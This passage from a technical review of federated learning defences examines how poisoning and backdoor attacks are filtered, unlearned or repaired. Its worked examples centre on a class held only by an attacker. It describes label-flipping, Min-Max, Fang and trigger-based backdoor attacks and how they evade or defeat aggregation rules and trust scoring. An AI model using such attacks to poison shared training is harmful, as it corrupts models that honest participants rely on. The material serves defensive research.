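| A Little Is Enough | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 8.5–10.3 |
| Min-Max | 57.2 | 65.4 | 73.5 | 10.3–13.6 |
| Fang | 49.0 | 55.0 | 64.0 | 14.6–17.4 |

In the Min-Max attack, malicious updates deviate as much as possible while staying no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In Fang's attack, the attacker also knows the aggregation rule and simulates it. Multi-Krum did worse under the three stronger attacks, admitting 17 to 35% of the attackers' models and never admitting the rare client's model.

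Under label flipping, the voters clearly favored models from the client with zeros. Multi-Krum kept five of the seven ordinary clients per round (71.4%), and the best voting version raised this to 85.1%. If the voting version's filter kept the same share of ordinary clients as Multi-Krum, the vote brought back about half of the rejected ordinary models, but nearly all of those from the client with zeros.

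### What the voters could check

Only one of the ten clients had zeros in its training data, but all ten had them in their test data, because Jiang and colleagues supplemented every client's test data from a small outside dataset that contained all the classes. In the 2023 experiment, too, each client drew its test images from a complete, balanced set. At that time they planned to try voters whose test data was as unbalanced as their training data, but in the 2024 experiments every voter again had test data for every class. They compare this setup to fault diagnosis, where a participant may have no fault data for training but can still use some for testing.

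Without such data the vote has nothing to go on. Suppose only one client has sevens, the shared model has not learned them yet, and the client's model has been rejected. The client may have labelled its sevens correctly or as ones. A voter with 180 images of the other digits and 20 sevens might get these results:

| Images classified correctly | Shared model | Client labels sevens "seven" | Client labels sevens "one" |
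|---|---|---|---|
| Other digits (of 180) | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Sevens (of 20) | 0 | 16 | 0 |

A voter without sevens can measure only the scores in the first row, which are the same for all three models. Because a tie counts as a yes, the voter approves the client's model however the client labelled the sevens. If the rule required an improvement, the voter would reject both versions of the client's model. Adding voters does not change the result if none of them has a seven.

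The mislabelled model can even score higher than the correct one. On test data without sevens, every answer of "seven" is a mistake, and the mislabelled model never gives that answer. If the correct model mistakes two ones for sevens, it loses the vote by 167 to 169.

The client with the sevens also gets a vote, but it would be evaluating its own update. An attacker that labels its sevens as ones for training can use the same false labels when it tests the update.

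Voters with correctly labelled sevens score the correct model higher, 185 to 169. Under the tie rule they would still accept the mislabelled one, because the shared model also gets every seven wrong. Once the shared model has learned sevens, mislabelled sevens lower its accuracy and voters can catch them. This may be why the 2023 method took about 20 rounds to start rejecting malicious models reliably.

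The method can still be useful even though it needs test data, because checking whether a model recognises a class takes far fewer examples than learning the class. If a model recognises 80% of sevens, the chance that it misses all of five randomly chosen ones is 0.03%. A federation with five trusted images of sevens could therefore confirm a client's knowledge, though it could hardly train a good model on them. Voters would do better to score each class separately, since recognising four more sevens can easily go unnoticed in overall accuracy.

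Even well-equipped voters would probably admit an attacker that labels its sevens correctly and hides a backdoor elsewhere. The model's accuracy on sevens would win votes, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not reveal a backdoor. None of the four attacks they tested was a backdoor attack. Their server also readmits or rejects each model as a whole, so it could not keep what the model learned about sevens without also keeping the backdoor.

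### A trusted dataset on the server

The server could do the checking itself, with the trusted-data defence that Perifanis and Pavlidis tested on sketches. In *FLTrust* (2020), Cao, Fang and colleagues define the trust score of client $i$'s update $g_i$ by comparing it with the server's own update $g_0$, which comes from 100 clean examples by default:

$$\mathrm{TS}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

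The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. The server rescales every update to the same length as its own, then averages them, weighted by trust score.

In one test, MNIST was spread unevenly among 100 clients, 20 of which were malicious. FLTrust's error rate was 5 or 6% under every attack, compared with 4% for plain averaging without an attack. Training on the server's 100 images alone gave an error rate of 21%, so the clients contributed knowledge that the server lacked.

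But a server with no sevens has the same problem as a voter with none. Its training images slightly lower the score for "seven", as any honest client's do if it has no sevens. Suppose an update has three numbers: one for general knowledge of digits, one for how strongly the shape of a seven suggests "one", and one for how strongly it suggests "seven". A client with correctly labelled sevens sends (0.4, −0.3, 0.6), and a client that labels them as ones sends (0.4, 0.6, −0.3). Their trust scores depend on the server's data:

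| Server's data | Server's update | Score for correct sevens | Score for mislabelled sevens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sevens | (0.8, 0, −0.1) | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Some sevens | (0.7, −0.2, 0.4) | 0.89 | 0.06 |

If the server's data contains no sevens, the server rates the mislabelled update above the correct one, because training without sevens and training on mislabelled sevens both lower the score for "seven". When the data includes sevens, the server rates the correct update much higher.

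The server may need only a few examples of each class. Cao and colleagues skewed the server's 100 images towards a single digit in the same MNIST setting. With 60 images of that digit and about four of each of the others, the error rate was at most 13% under any attack. With 80 images of it and about two of each of the others, the error rate was 11% without an attack but 86% and 90% under the two worst attacks. When all 100 images showed the same digit, the error rate was 80% even without an attack. Many honest clients had examples of each digit in these tests, so the server may need more examples to judge a class that only one client has.

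Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, shift each client's update towards the server's, whereas FLTrust only reduces its weight. When they removed three whole classes from the server's data but left them in the clients' data, accuracy fell, because the server's update pointed the wrong way for the missing classes and the correction passed this error on. The method still beat FLTrust with a complete dataset. They also warn that FLTrust can exclude honest clients with very skewed data by giving them a score of zero.

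### Substitutes from similar clients

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, give rejected clients a second chance without any test data. In each round, the server finds the five layers of the network where the clients' updates differ most in direction. It groups the clients by those layers, trusts the largest group and treats the rest as suspects. It then scores how each client's model deviates from the average over many rounds, and restores the suspects whose scores look honest, at a weight of 0.7. (The text says that honest clients score high, but the rule restores the low scorers, so one of the two must be the wrong way round.)

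The server treats the remaining suspects as malicious. For each one, it finds the trusted client with the most similar update and copies that client's version of the five layers over the attacker's. It keeps the attacker's other layers and gives the combined model a weight of 0.3. In a large network, the combined model is therefore still partly the attacker's. In the four-layer network that Abacha and colleagues used for MNIST, it may be a complete copy of the trusted client's model, unless they count weights and biases as separate layers.

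They tested the defence on 20 clients with uneven data, four of which planted backdoors. These are the averages over three kinds of backdoor attack, in per cent:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.05 | 81.91 | 69.75 | 76.62 |
| FLAME | 83.30 | 1.79 | 56.75 | 0.29 |
| FedSurrogate | 87.65 | 1.77 | 66.68 | 0.24 |

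FedSurrogate stopped the backdoors about as well as FLAME and lost much less accuracy. It wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 9.1% of honest clients, depending on the dataset and attack, while FLAME flagged about 32%. Restoring suspected clients helped more than any other step, adding 1.56 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The defence fails as attackers approach half of the clients. The attack success rate rises from 15.3% when they make up 40% of clients to 74.9% at 45%.

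Abacha and colleagues did not test a class that only an attacker held. The restoring step might not even help an honest client that was the only one with a class, since it restores suspected clients that resemble the average over time.

A substitute cannot supply the missing class either. If only the attacker has sevens, no trusted client has learned to connect the shape of a seven with the answer "seven". In the earlier pixel example, leaving out the client with the exclusive digit changes the average from +0.045 to −0.05. Replacing its +0.9 with another client's −0.05, at a weight of 0.3, counts that other client 1.3 times, and the average is still −0.05.

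Some of the attacker's knowledge may still get through in the layers that FedSurrogate does not replace. The last layer is probably among the five it replaces, since an attacker that holds a class no one else has will differ sharply from the other participants in that layer. The attacker's earlier layers could still contribute features that respond to the shape of a seven, but nothing would connect those features to the answer "seven".

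## Reusing the features of a poisoned network

With FedSurrogate, an attacker's early layers may reach the shared model but still be useless, because nothing links them to the right answer. The network's last layer provides that link, and it is small enough to retrain with far fewer examples than a whole network needs. In experiments outside federated learning, retraining the last layer has recovered a good deal from networks trained entirely on poisoned images. Some federated defences also treat the early layers and the last layer separately to keep backdoors out, but none has been tried on a class that only an attacker has examples of.

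### Features and classifier

Most of the results below use ResNet-18, whose earlier layers turn each image into 512 features. With ten classes, its last layer, the classifier, has 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million parameters.

False labels most directly affect the classifier. Suppose a network has two features, one for a long stroke and one for a bar across the top, so that a one produces (1, 0) and a seven produces (1, 1). If an attacker labels its sevens as ones, the weights for "one" might become (2, 0), and both digits would score 2 for "one". Someone with a few correctly labelled sevens could retrain the classifier and get weights such as (1, 2) for "seven". A seven would then score 3 for "seven" and 2 for "one", while a one would score 1 for "seven" and 2 for "one".

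This only works if the second feature exists. Training on the attacker's labels doesn't teach the network to tell sevens from ones, so if recognizing the other digits didn't require the bar, the network might produce (1, 0) for both sevens and ones, and no classifier could separate them using these features.

### Images altered to be unlearnable

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, poisoned images for a benign reason. They wanted people to be able to post photos that companies could not usefully train on. Their method leaves the labels correct and adds noise too faint to see, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. It chooses the noise $\delta$ to make the training loss as small as possible:

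$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

When the loss on an image is already small, training on that image changes the model little. An untrained model with ten classes gives the right label a probability of about 0.1, so the gradient of the loss with respect to that label's score is about −0.9. If noise added to the image raises the probability to 0.99 by itself, the gradient shrinks to −0.01. ResNet-18 scored 94.77% on clean CIFAR-10 test images after normal training and 19.93% after training on the altered images.

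Huang and colleagues also poisoned a single class, which resembles the case of an attacker with an exclusive class, although the training was not federated. They altered every training image of a bird and left the other nine classes unchanged. When all the birds shared one noise pattern, the model misclassified almost every clean bird, while its accuracy on the other classes hardly fell. In a similar test, they added altered ships to CIFAR-100, and the model recognised 60% of clean ships early in training but later lost this ability.

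Their test on faces shows the split between features and classifier. They altered the photos of 50 of the 10,575 people in a collection. The trained model named those 50 correctly in only 16% of clean photos, compared with 86% for everyone else. Its features still worked well for checking whether two photos showed the same person, even for the 50, though less well than for the others. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the 10,525 unaltered people, whose photos were enough to train good facial features; the photos of the 50 may have contributed nothing.

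### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) address a different problem in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. A network may learn to recognise an object partly by its usual background, but it often learns features of the object as well. Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the feature layers fixed and trains a new last layer on a small dataset without the misleading association.

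Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, applied it to eleven kinds of poisoned CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on each for 60 epochs (passes over the data) and saved a checkpoint after every one. For each checkpoint, they trained a new classifier on 5,000 clean, labelled images, a tenth of the original training set. The table compares normal training with the best checkpoint after retraining, in per cent:

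| Poison | Normal training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising noise | 7.96 | 69.99 |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 10.03 | 66.79 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77 | 58.73 |
| NTGA (noise based on a theory of how networks generalise) | 40.78 | 57.12 |
| One altered pixel, the same for each class | 15.35 | 47.70 |
| Error-minimising noise, per image | 24.56 | 39.56 |
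| Error-minimising noise, per class | 14.49 | 34.09 |
| No training at all | – | 35.97 |

The last row is the baseline, where a new classifier reaches 35.97% using features from a network with random parameters. Six of the eleven poisons left features that gave at least ten points more. Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise left features barely better than random ones, and the version with one pattern per class left them slightly worse.

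The best features often came early. With autoregressive and random noise, the network learned real features in the first few epochs, and features of the noise then gradually displaced them. Huang and colleagues' model fits the same pattern, since it recognised some ships and then lost them. Error-maximising noise behaved differently because it imitates features that real networks use, much like the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues studied. With this noise, the features kept improving, and the final checkpoint still reached nearly 70%. A defender therefore can't simply take an early checkpoint and needs clean test images to choose one. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report the best result on the test set itself, which slightly inflates it.

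A bigger reservation is that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues don't report how well a whole network does when trained on the 5,000 clean images alone. Huang and colleagues trained one on 10,000 clean images, and it scored 84.30%, well above anything in the table. The retraining results are good evidence that poisoned networks contain useful features, but they don't show that reusing those features works better than training a new network on the same clean data.

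The results also vary with the network and the data. A vision transformer gained at least seven points over its untrained version with every poison, but GoogLeNet, an older image network, did worse than its untrained version with five of them. Random noise left good features on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the features it left scored 27.35%, below the 32.05% of an untrained network.

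The choice of layer may be part of the problem. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard useful information before the last layer. Training the new classifier on features from all layers improved accuracy on the groups where accuracy had been lowest.

### Recovery from the images themselves

Anyone who has the poisoned images can do much better. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains on the worst small alteration of each image, and reached between 84% and 87% accuracy for nine of the eleven poisons they tested. They also removed noise by training a simple linear classifier on the pixels and deleting the ten directions it relied on, which raised accuracy from 15.35% to 87.94% for the poison that alters a single pixel. *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable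 Datasets* (Kim and Sandoval-Segura, 2024) addresses a poison that blurs each class differently. Random sharpening followed by removing fine detail raised accuracy from 23.25% to 78.53%.

None of these methods needs clean training images, because the poisoned images have correct labels. But a federated server never receives the training images, and an attacker has no reason to clean its own images.

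Kim and Sandoval-Segura also tested what poisoned networks respond to. When they added the noise of the wrong class to test images, accuracy fell to between 0% and 6.38% for four poisons, so the networks' answers followed the noise almost completely. The test measures only the final answer, which is not enough to support their conclusion that the networks had learned the noise instead of useful features. Features from a network trained on one of the four poisons, a pattern of coloured squares, reached 48.09% accuracy in the retraining experiment.

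Feature layers already trained on clean data can protect a network from some poisons. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, started from a network pretrained on ordinary photos and froze some of its four blocks of layers. Training on data poisoned with autoregressive noise gave 79.27% accuracy on clean images when the first two blocks were frozen, compared with 12.41% when the last two were. They argue that the early layers, once trained on natural images, filter out the noise. A federation that starts from a good public model might get the same protection, though not against every poison. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that a pretrained ResNet-18 could learn from most older unlearnable datasets, but they then designed noise that cut its accuracy to 14.40%.

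It is also unclear whether poisoned images improve accuracy once clean ones are available. In Huang and colleagues' tests, adding images with error-minimising noise to a clean set raised accuracy slightly, by 2.6 points when the poisoned images made up 80% of the total. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), adding poisoned images to a clean half of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 91.16% to 69.68%.

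### Backdoors in the shared features

In personalised federated learning, each client gets a model suited to its own data. One such method, FedRep, averages only the feature layers and lets each client keep its own classifier. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested four kinds of backdoor attack on FedRep, and none succeeded more than 20% of the time.

The shared features still encoded the backdoor. When Qin and colleagues plotted these features, most images with the trigger fell into a single cluster. Honest clients were safe because their own classifiers had never learned to connect that cluster with the attacker's label.

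Qin and colleagues then tried to get the same benefit for ordinarily trained models by having each client retrain the classifier on its own clean data. For a ResNet-18 with a small pixel trigger, the attack success rate went from 89.2% to 90.1%. Resetting the classifier to random values before retraining lowered the rate to 39.3%, and with a smaller network it lowered the rate from 76.5% to 6.4%.

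The gradient suggests why the reset matters. Training on an image changes each classifier weight in proportion to the value of the feature it multiplies. Clean images barely activate the trigger's feature, so training on them hardly changes the weight connecting that feature to the attacker's label, whereas a reset erases that weight's learned value.

*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) reports that retraining a network's last layer, its classifier, removes backdoors when 10% of the training data is poisoned but fails at 1%. At 10%, the features of triggered images are clearly separate from those of clean ones, but at 1% they overlap. A lone attacker in a large federation is closer to the 1% case. In Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, about 0.55% of all training images were poisoned.

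### FL-PLAS and large numbers of attackers

*FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses partial sharing as a defence against large numbers of attackers. In each round, clients train their whole model but upload only the feature layers. The server averages these layers and sends them back, and each client combines them with the classifier it kept. The server doesn't compare clients, so it cannot reject an honest one for having unusual data.

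The idea came from a swap test on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues trained one clean network and one with a backdoor, then exchanged their classifiers. The attack success rate was 100% when clean features were combined with the backdoored classifier, and 10% when backdoored features were combined with the clean classifier, which is about the target digit's share of the test images. A classifier normally fails on the features of a separately trained network, so the two networks presumably shared a starting point. The networks were also tiny, and two of their four layers were treated as the classifier.

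The main tests had 100 clients with uneven data, up to 90 of them malicious. Each attacker poisoned 30% of its images. These are the results with 90 attackers, as attack success rate / accuracy on clean images, in per cent:

| Attack | Plain average | FLTrust | FL-PLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, MNIST | 100 / 97 | 10 / 95 | 10 / 94 |
| Trigger, CIFAR-10 | 35 / 65 | 11 / 79 | 5 / 76 |
| Trigger, CIFAR-100 | 49 / 34 | 1 / 45 | 1 / 47 |
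| Green cars labelled "bird" | 46 / 76 | 1 / 73 | 0.4 / 77 |
| Southwest planes labelled "truck" | 84 / 69 | 85 / 71 | 47 / 75 |

FL-PLAS matched or beat FLTrust against every attack, without the clean dataset that FLTrust needs. It can tolerate a malicious majority because honest clients never import an attacker's classifier, and they retrain the shared features on their own data each round. The attackers' updates also helped, because 70 per cent of their images were clean. If clients had similar amounts of data, nearly three quarters of the images behind each average were clean.

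The Southwest planes from *Attack of the Tails* are the exception. Training the network to label them as trucks probably moves their features towards those of trucks, and even a classifier trained on correct labels will then classify them as trucks. Here the harm is in the features, so keeping the classifier local gives much less protection. A client that labels its sevens as ones could do the same kind of damage.

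The protection also depends on where the network is split. With 90 attackers on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 10.9% when 11 of the 13 layers were shared and 36.9% when 12 were shared, so the backdoor was evidently not confined to the last layer. Keeping more layers private lowers accuracy, especially in a small network, as the MNIST result shows. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) demonstrates backdoors that work against personalised methods, including those that share only part of the model.

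The reported average accuracy of 76% is surprisingly high. By a rough calculation, the way Zhang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 would leave a typical client without any images of about a third of the classes. A classifier trained only on that client's data should miss those classes, which would cap its accuracy at around 67%. Zhang and colleagues mention pretrained models in passing, so perhaps every client began with a classifier that already covered all ten classes.

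Without such a start, FL-PLAS would stop exclusive knowledge from spreading even among honest clients. If one honest client has all the sevens, plain averaging shares both the features of a seven and the weights for the answer "seven". FL-PLAS shares only the features, and the other clients' own training lowers their score for "seven".

### Noisy clients as bad teachers

*Federated Learning with Extremely Noisy Clients via Negative Distillation* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents FedNed, a method for getting useful information from clients whose labels are almost all wrong. Distillation normally trains one model to match another's predictions. FedNed instead uses the noisy client's model as a "bad teacher" and trains the shared model to make predictions that differ from the teacher's.

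The server first measures how uncertain each client's model is on 128 unlabelled public images and excludes the most uncertain models from the average. It then adjusts the averaged model on the same images. If $t$ is the list of probabilities from an excluded model, the target is the softmax of $1/t$. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the reciprocals are 1.4, 5 and 10, and the target becomes 0.0002, 0.007 and 0.993. Taken literally, the formula pushes hard towards the answer that the noisy model rates least likely, rather than just discouraging its favourite. When the labels are random, there is no particular reason for that least likely answer to be right.

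FedNed also has each excluded client train a second model, using its own images but labels predicted by the shared model. The server includes this model in the average unless it looks noisy as well. Lu and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10, with 20 clients, five of which had 99% of their labels wrong:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Average everyone | 74.26 |
| Exclude noisy clients | 79.95 |
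| Exclude, with negative distillation | 81.91 |
| Exclude, with predicted labels | 81.30 |
| All parts together | 82.07 |

Exclusion accounts for most of the gain. Negative distillation adds about two points, and it uses the noisy clients at most as examples of what not to predict. Telling a model that an image is not a one leaves nine possible digits. If all ten digits were equally likely, this would provide 0.15 bits of information, compared with 3.32 bits for the correct label.

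FedNed's extra step may mostly act as a general correction to the averaged model, rather than teaching it what to avoid. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photos was 84.97% when the public images were other photos and 84.89% when they were handwritten digits, yet a noisy model's predictions on digits can hardly carry much information about aeroplanes or frogs. Lu and colleagues don't report a run with an untrained network as the bad teacher, which would have tested this explanation.

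Using the predicted labels comes closer to extracting knowledge, because the noisy client's real images shape the features. But this method relies on the client following instructions, which an attacker need not do. It also can't introduce a new class. If the shared model has never learned "seven", it will label the client's sevens as something else.

### Naming an exclusive class

Good features can group images of the same class, as with the 50 faces, but they don't determine the class's label. An attacker's own classifier may assign the right label if the attacker labelled its sevens correctly, but nobody can check that without trusted sevens. A server that wants to reuse the features therefore needs at least a few correctly labelled examples of the class, though the minimum number is unknown. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used about 500 clean images per class, and a federation with 500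 trusted sevens would already have much of what the attacker could offer.

None of the federated experiments in this section gave an attacker a class that no honest client had. The gradient purification test did this with the digit one, but it kept the whole model and never retrained the last layer. Huang and colleagues' bird experiment is the closest case in this section, but it did not retrain the classifier on clean bird data afterwards.

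That experiment would be simple to run in a federation. An attacker would hold all the sevens, and after training, the server would fit a new last layer using five, 20 or 100 trusted sevens. The result would need to be compared with the same retraining on a network trained without the attacker, because a network can also learn about strokes and corners from honest clients' ones, fours and nines, and those features might be enough to recognise a seven.

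## Erasing an attacker's contribution after training

A server often identifies an attacker only after that attacker has influenced the model for many rounds. GPD leaves this influence in the weights and relies on later training to remove it. Federated unlearning tries to remove it without retraining the model from scratch. Two recent methods, FedUP and FAUN, cut the success rate of backdoors to 5% or less in their tests, with little loss of accuracy on clean data. But both are designed to match a model trained without the attacker, which would not have learned to recognize a class found only in the attacker's data.

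### Replaying the training without the attacker

The obvious remedy is to exclude the attackers and train again, but then every remaining client has to repeat all its work. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, shift most of that work to the server, which stores every model and every client's update from the original training. Once it knows who the attackers are, it starts from a fresh model and estimates what each remaining client would now send:

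$$\hat g = \bar g + H\,(\hat w - \bar w)$$

Here $\bar g$ is the client's update from the same round of the original training, $\bar w$ is the model the client had then, $\hat w$ is the model in the new run, and $H$ estimates how quickly the client's gradient changes with the parameters. Suppose a client sent an update of 0.50 when a parameter was 2.0. If the parameter is now 1.6 and $H$ is 0.3, the estimate is 0.50 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.38. To keep errors from building up, the clients compute real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five.

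In one MNIST test, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on clean images, and FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work of retraining. However, it needs a lot of storage, since with 100 clients and 2,000 rounds the server keeps 200,000 updates, each as large as the model.

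### FedUP and the contested weights

*FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) needs only the models that clients sent in the latest round. The server averages the benign clients' models and, separately, the malicious clients' models. It scores each weight by squaring the difference between the two averages and multiplying the result by the weight's size in the shared model. It then sets the highest-scoring weights in each layer of the benign average to zero. The benign clients train for a few more rounds to repair the damage this causes.

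(The printed algorithm multiplies by the weight itself, including its sign, so it would pass over large negative weights. The text talks about magnitude, which is presumably what Romandini and colleagues intended.)

Suppose an attacker has the only sevens, labels them correctly, and also plants a trigger that makes the model answer "one". Four of the weights might look like this:

| Weight | Shared model | Benign average | Malicious average | Score |
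|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stroke → "one" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.009 |
| Trigger → "one" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.128 |
| Top bar → "seven" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.200 |
| Corner pixel → "four" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.025 |

If the server zeroes one weight, it removes the model's knowledge of sevens and leaves the backdoor. If it zeroes two, it removes both. The numbers are invented, but the conflict also occurs in real training. Honest clients without sevens lower the score for "seven" in every round and the attacker raises it, so the two groups keep disagreeing even after the model has converged. FedUP uses this kind of disagreement to choose which weights to zero. The honest clients can't restore the lost weight afterwards because they have no sevens.

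Romandini and colleagues tested FedUP with 5, 10 or 20 clients, of which 30% to 45% were malicious. Each attacker corrupted a tenth of its data, either by swapping labels or by adding a white 3-by-3 square. These are the results with nine attackers among 20 clients, in per cent:

| Attack and data | Attack success before / after | Attack success, retrained model | Clean accuracy before / after | Rounds: FedUP / retraining |
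|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, CIFAR-10, even | 42 / 4 | 5 | 79 / 79 | 2 / 67 |
| Label flipping, CIFAR-10, uneven | 29 / 8 | 7 | 79 / 79 | 2 / 66 |
| Label flipping, FashionMNIST, even | 69 / 6 | 5 | 83 / 82 | 1 / 35 |
| Label flipping, FashionMNIST, uneven | 24 / 6 | 5 | 89 / 88 | 2 / 41 |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10, even | 93 / 3 | 2 | 75 / 74 | 3 / 37 |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10, uneven | 90 / 3 | 2 | 73 / 71 | 2 / 47 |

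The attacks almost disappeared within three rounds. FedUP needs to zero only 3% to 12% of the weights, but Romandini and colleagues report the percentage that worked best in each setting, and a real server would have to guess it. They give clean accuracy before and after FedUP but not for the retrained model, so it is unclear whether the finished model kept anything useful from the attackers.

In one backdoor test of FedUP with ten clients, four of them malicious, the server wrongly treated one of the six honest clients as an attacker. Accuracy on that client's own images fell from 99% to 86%, while accuracy on the test set stayed at 76%. A model that had never seen those images would presumably have scored about 76% on them too, so FedUP left much of the client's influence intact. Romandini and colleagues consider this desirable because the client's data was sound. In a separate test without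 attackers, the server zeroed 30% of the weights, and accuracy on the removed client's images fell to the test-set level. These results suggest that, at its usual settings, FedUP mostly removes the parts of a client's contribution that differ from the others'. This spares an honest client whose data resembles everyone else's, but does little to protect knowledge of a class that only one client has.

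### FAUN and opposing updates

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FAUN, a method that tries to move the model in the opposite direction from the attack. FAUN estimates the attack's direction by averaging each attacker's last ten updates. The server then uses a small set of clean "proxy" data to search for the small change that would most harm the model on that data, and adds this change to the attacker's average. It averages the results over all attackers and subtracts them from the model, while the benign clients train as usual. After ten rounds, the subtraction stops and the benign clients train for another 40 rounds.

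For example, if an attacker's recent updates changed two parameters by (0.3, 0.1) on average, and the most harmful extra push is (0.1, 0.2), the server subtracts (0.4, 0.3). The extra push is meant to cover harm that the recent average understates. (The printed formulas treat updates as gradients, which ordinary training already subtracts. Subtracting an attacker's gradient again would repeat the attack, so at least one sign must be wrong.)

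The average of the attacker's updates also includes its useful training. If its recent updates strengthened the answer "seven", subtracting them weakens that answer. Proxy data with correctly labelled sevens might offset some of this, because the most harmful push would then include damage to sevens, and subtracting that damage should help. If the proxy data has no sevens, the method does nothing to protect the model's accuracy on them.

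In the main tests, six of 20 clients were malicious, and each put a trigger in 10% of its data. The triggers were a white square for MNIST, a red X for CIFAR-10 and a rare word for AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories. Results are in per cent:

| Dataset | Attack success: poisoned / FAUN / retrained | Clean accuracy: poisoned / FAUN / retrained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 97.8 / 97.3 / 97.8 |
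| CIFAR-10 | 88.2 / 1.3 / 0.2 | 83.9 / 84.4 / 84.5 |
| AG News | 44.2 / 2.7 / 0.7 | 88.6 / 90.2 / 90.3 |

FAUN also repaired models after an attack meant to ruin them altogether. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut accuracy to 31.3%. FAUN raised it to 82.2%, compared with 84.5% for retraining.

On MNIST, FAUN took 124 seconds to remove the backdoor, while retraining took 406 and FedRecover took 744. The comparison favors FAUN because it ran for 50 rounds and retraining ran for 200. At the same speed per round, 50 rounds of retraining would have taken about 100 seconds. Retraining might have come close to its final accuracy by then, since MNIST is easy to learn, but Zhao and colleagues don't report its accuracy after 50 rounds. FedRecover's time is also a poor measure of its value, because the method reduces the clients' work by giving more to the server.

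FAUN needs far less storage than FedRecover, but slightly more than Zhao and colleagues suggest. They describe keeping a short window of the malicious clients' updates. A server doesn't know in advance which clients are malicious, so it has to keep every client's updates for that window. With 20 clients and a ten-round window, that is 200 updates.

### The retrained model as a yardstick

FedRecover, FedUP and FAUN all treat a model retrained without the attackers as the ideal. This is the attacker-excluded baseline again, but a defence that keeps useful knowledge tries to beat that baseline on the exclusive class, and unlearning tries to match it. The survey *Federated Unlearning* states the goal formally as

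$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(g(w^u)\,\|\,g(w^r)\bigr) < \epsilon$$

where $w^u$ is the unlearned model, $w^r$ is the retrained one, $g$ is anything an observer might compute from the weights, and the KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. At zero, nobody could tell from the weights that the removed client had ever taken part.

Suppose a test set has 100 images of each of the ten digits. One attacker has all the training images of sevens, labels them correctly and plants a backdoor. Two unlearning methods then try to repair the model:

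| Model | Sevens correct (of 100) | Other digits correct (of 900) | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 95 | 855 | 90% |
| Retrained without the attacker | 0 | 855 | 1% |
| Method A | 0 | 855 | 1% |
| Method B | 80 | 855 | 1% |

Method A is perfect by this standard, although it has 0% accuracy on sevens. Method B removes the backdoor equally well and classifies 80 more images correctly, but it is rated worse because its answers differ from the retrained model's.

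Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026) report a very similar result in *Split Federated Unlearning*. In split federated learning, each client runs the early layers of a network and a server runs the rest. Ten clients held different labels, presumably one MNIST digit each, and then one client left. The retrained model scored 89.71% on the remaining clients' data, 0% on the departed client's data and 81.07% on the test set. One unlearning method still scored 95.24% on the departed client's data, and it scored 86.60% on the test set, higher than the retrained model.

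Chen and colleagues rate each method by its average distance from the retrained model on four measures, so the higher test accuracy increased this method's average gap, which was 27.09 points. Another method nearly destroyed the model, leaving it with 15.02% accuracy on the remaining clients' data, but its average gap was not much larger, at 33.65 points.

The client that left in this experiment was honest, and a client that asks to be forgotten can reasonably object if the model retains information from its data. If the client were an attacker, the same score would penalise a method for keeping the useful knowledge in the attacker's updates.

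Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, make the logic explicit. They argue that unlearning should delete what only the departing client supplied and keep what the remaining clients' data also supports. They score each of the client's examples by how much likelier the model is to classify it correctly when the client takes part:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x, y) = \Pr[\text{correct with the client}] - \Pr[\text{correct without it}]$$

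In the example above, a typical seven scores 0.95 − 0 = 0.95, so it counts as almost pure memorisation, even though the model can recognise sevens it has never seen. Wei and colleagues therefore want to delete the beneficial component that Li, Miao and colleagues want to keep.

### The case for the retrained standard

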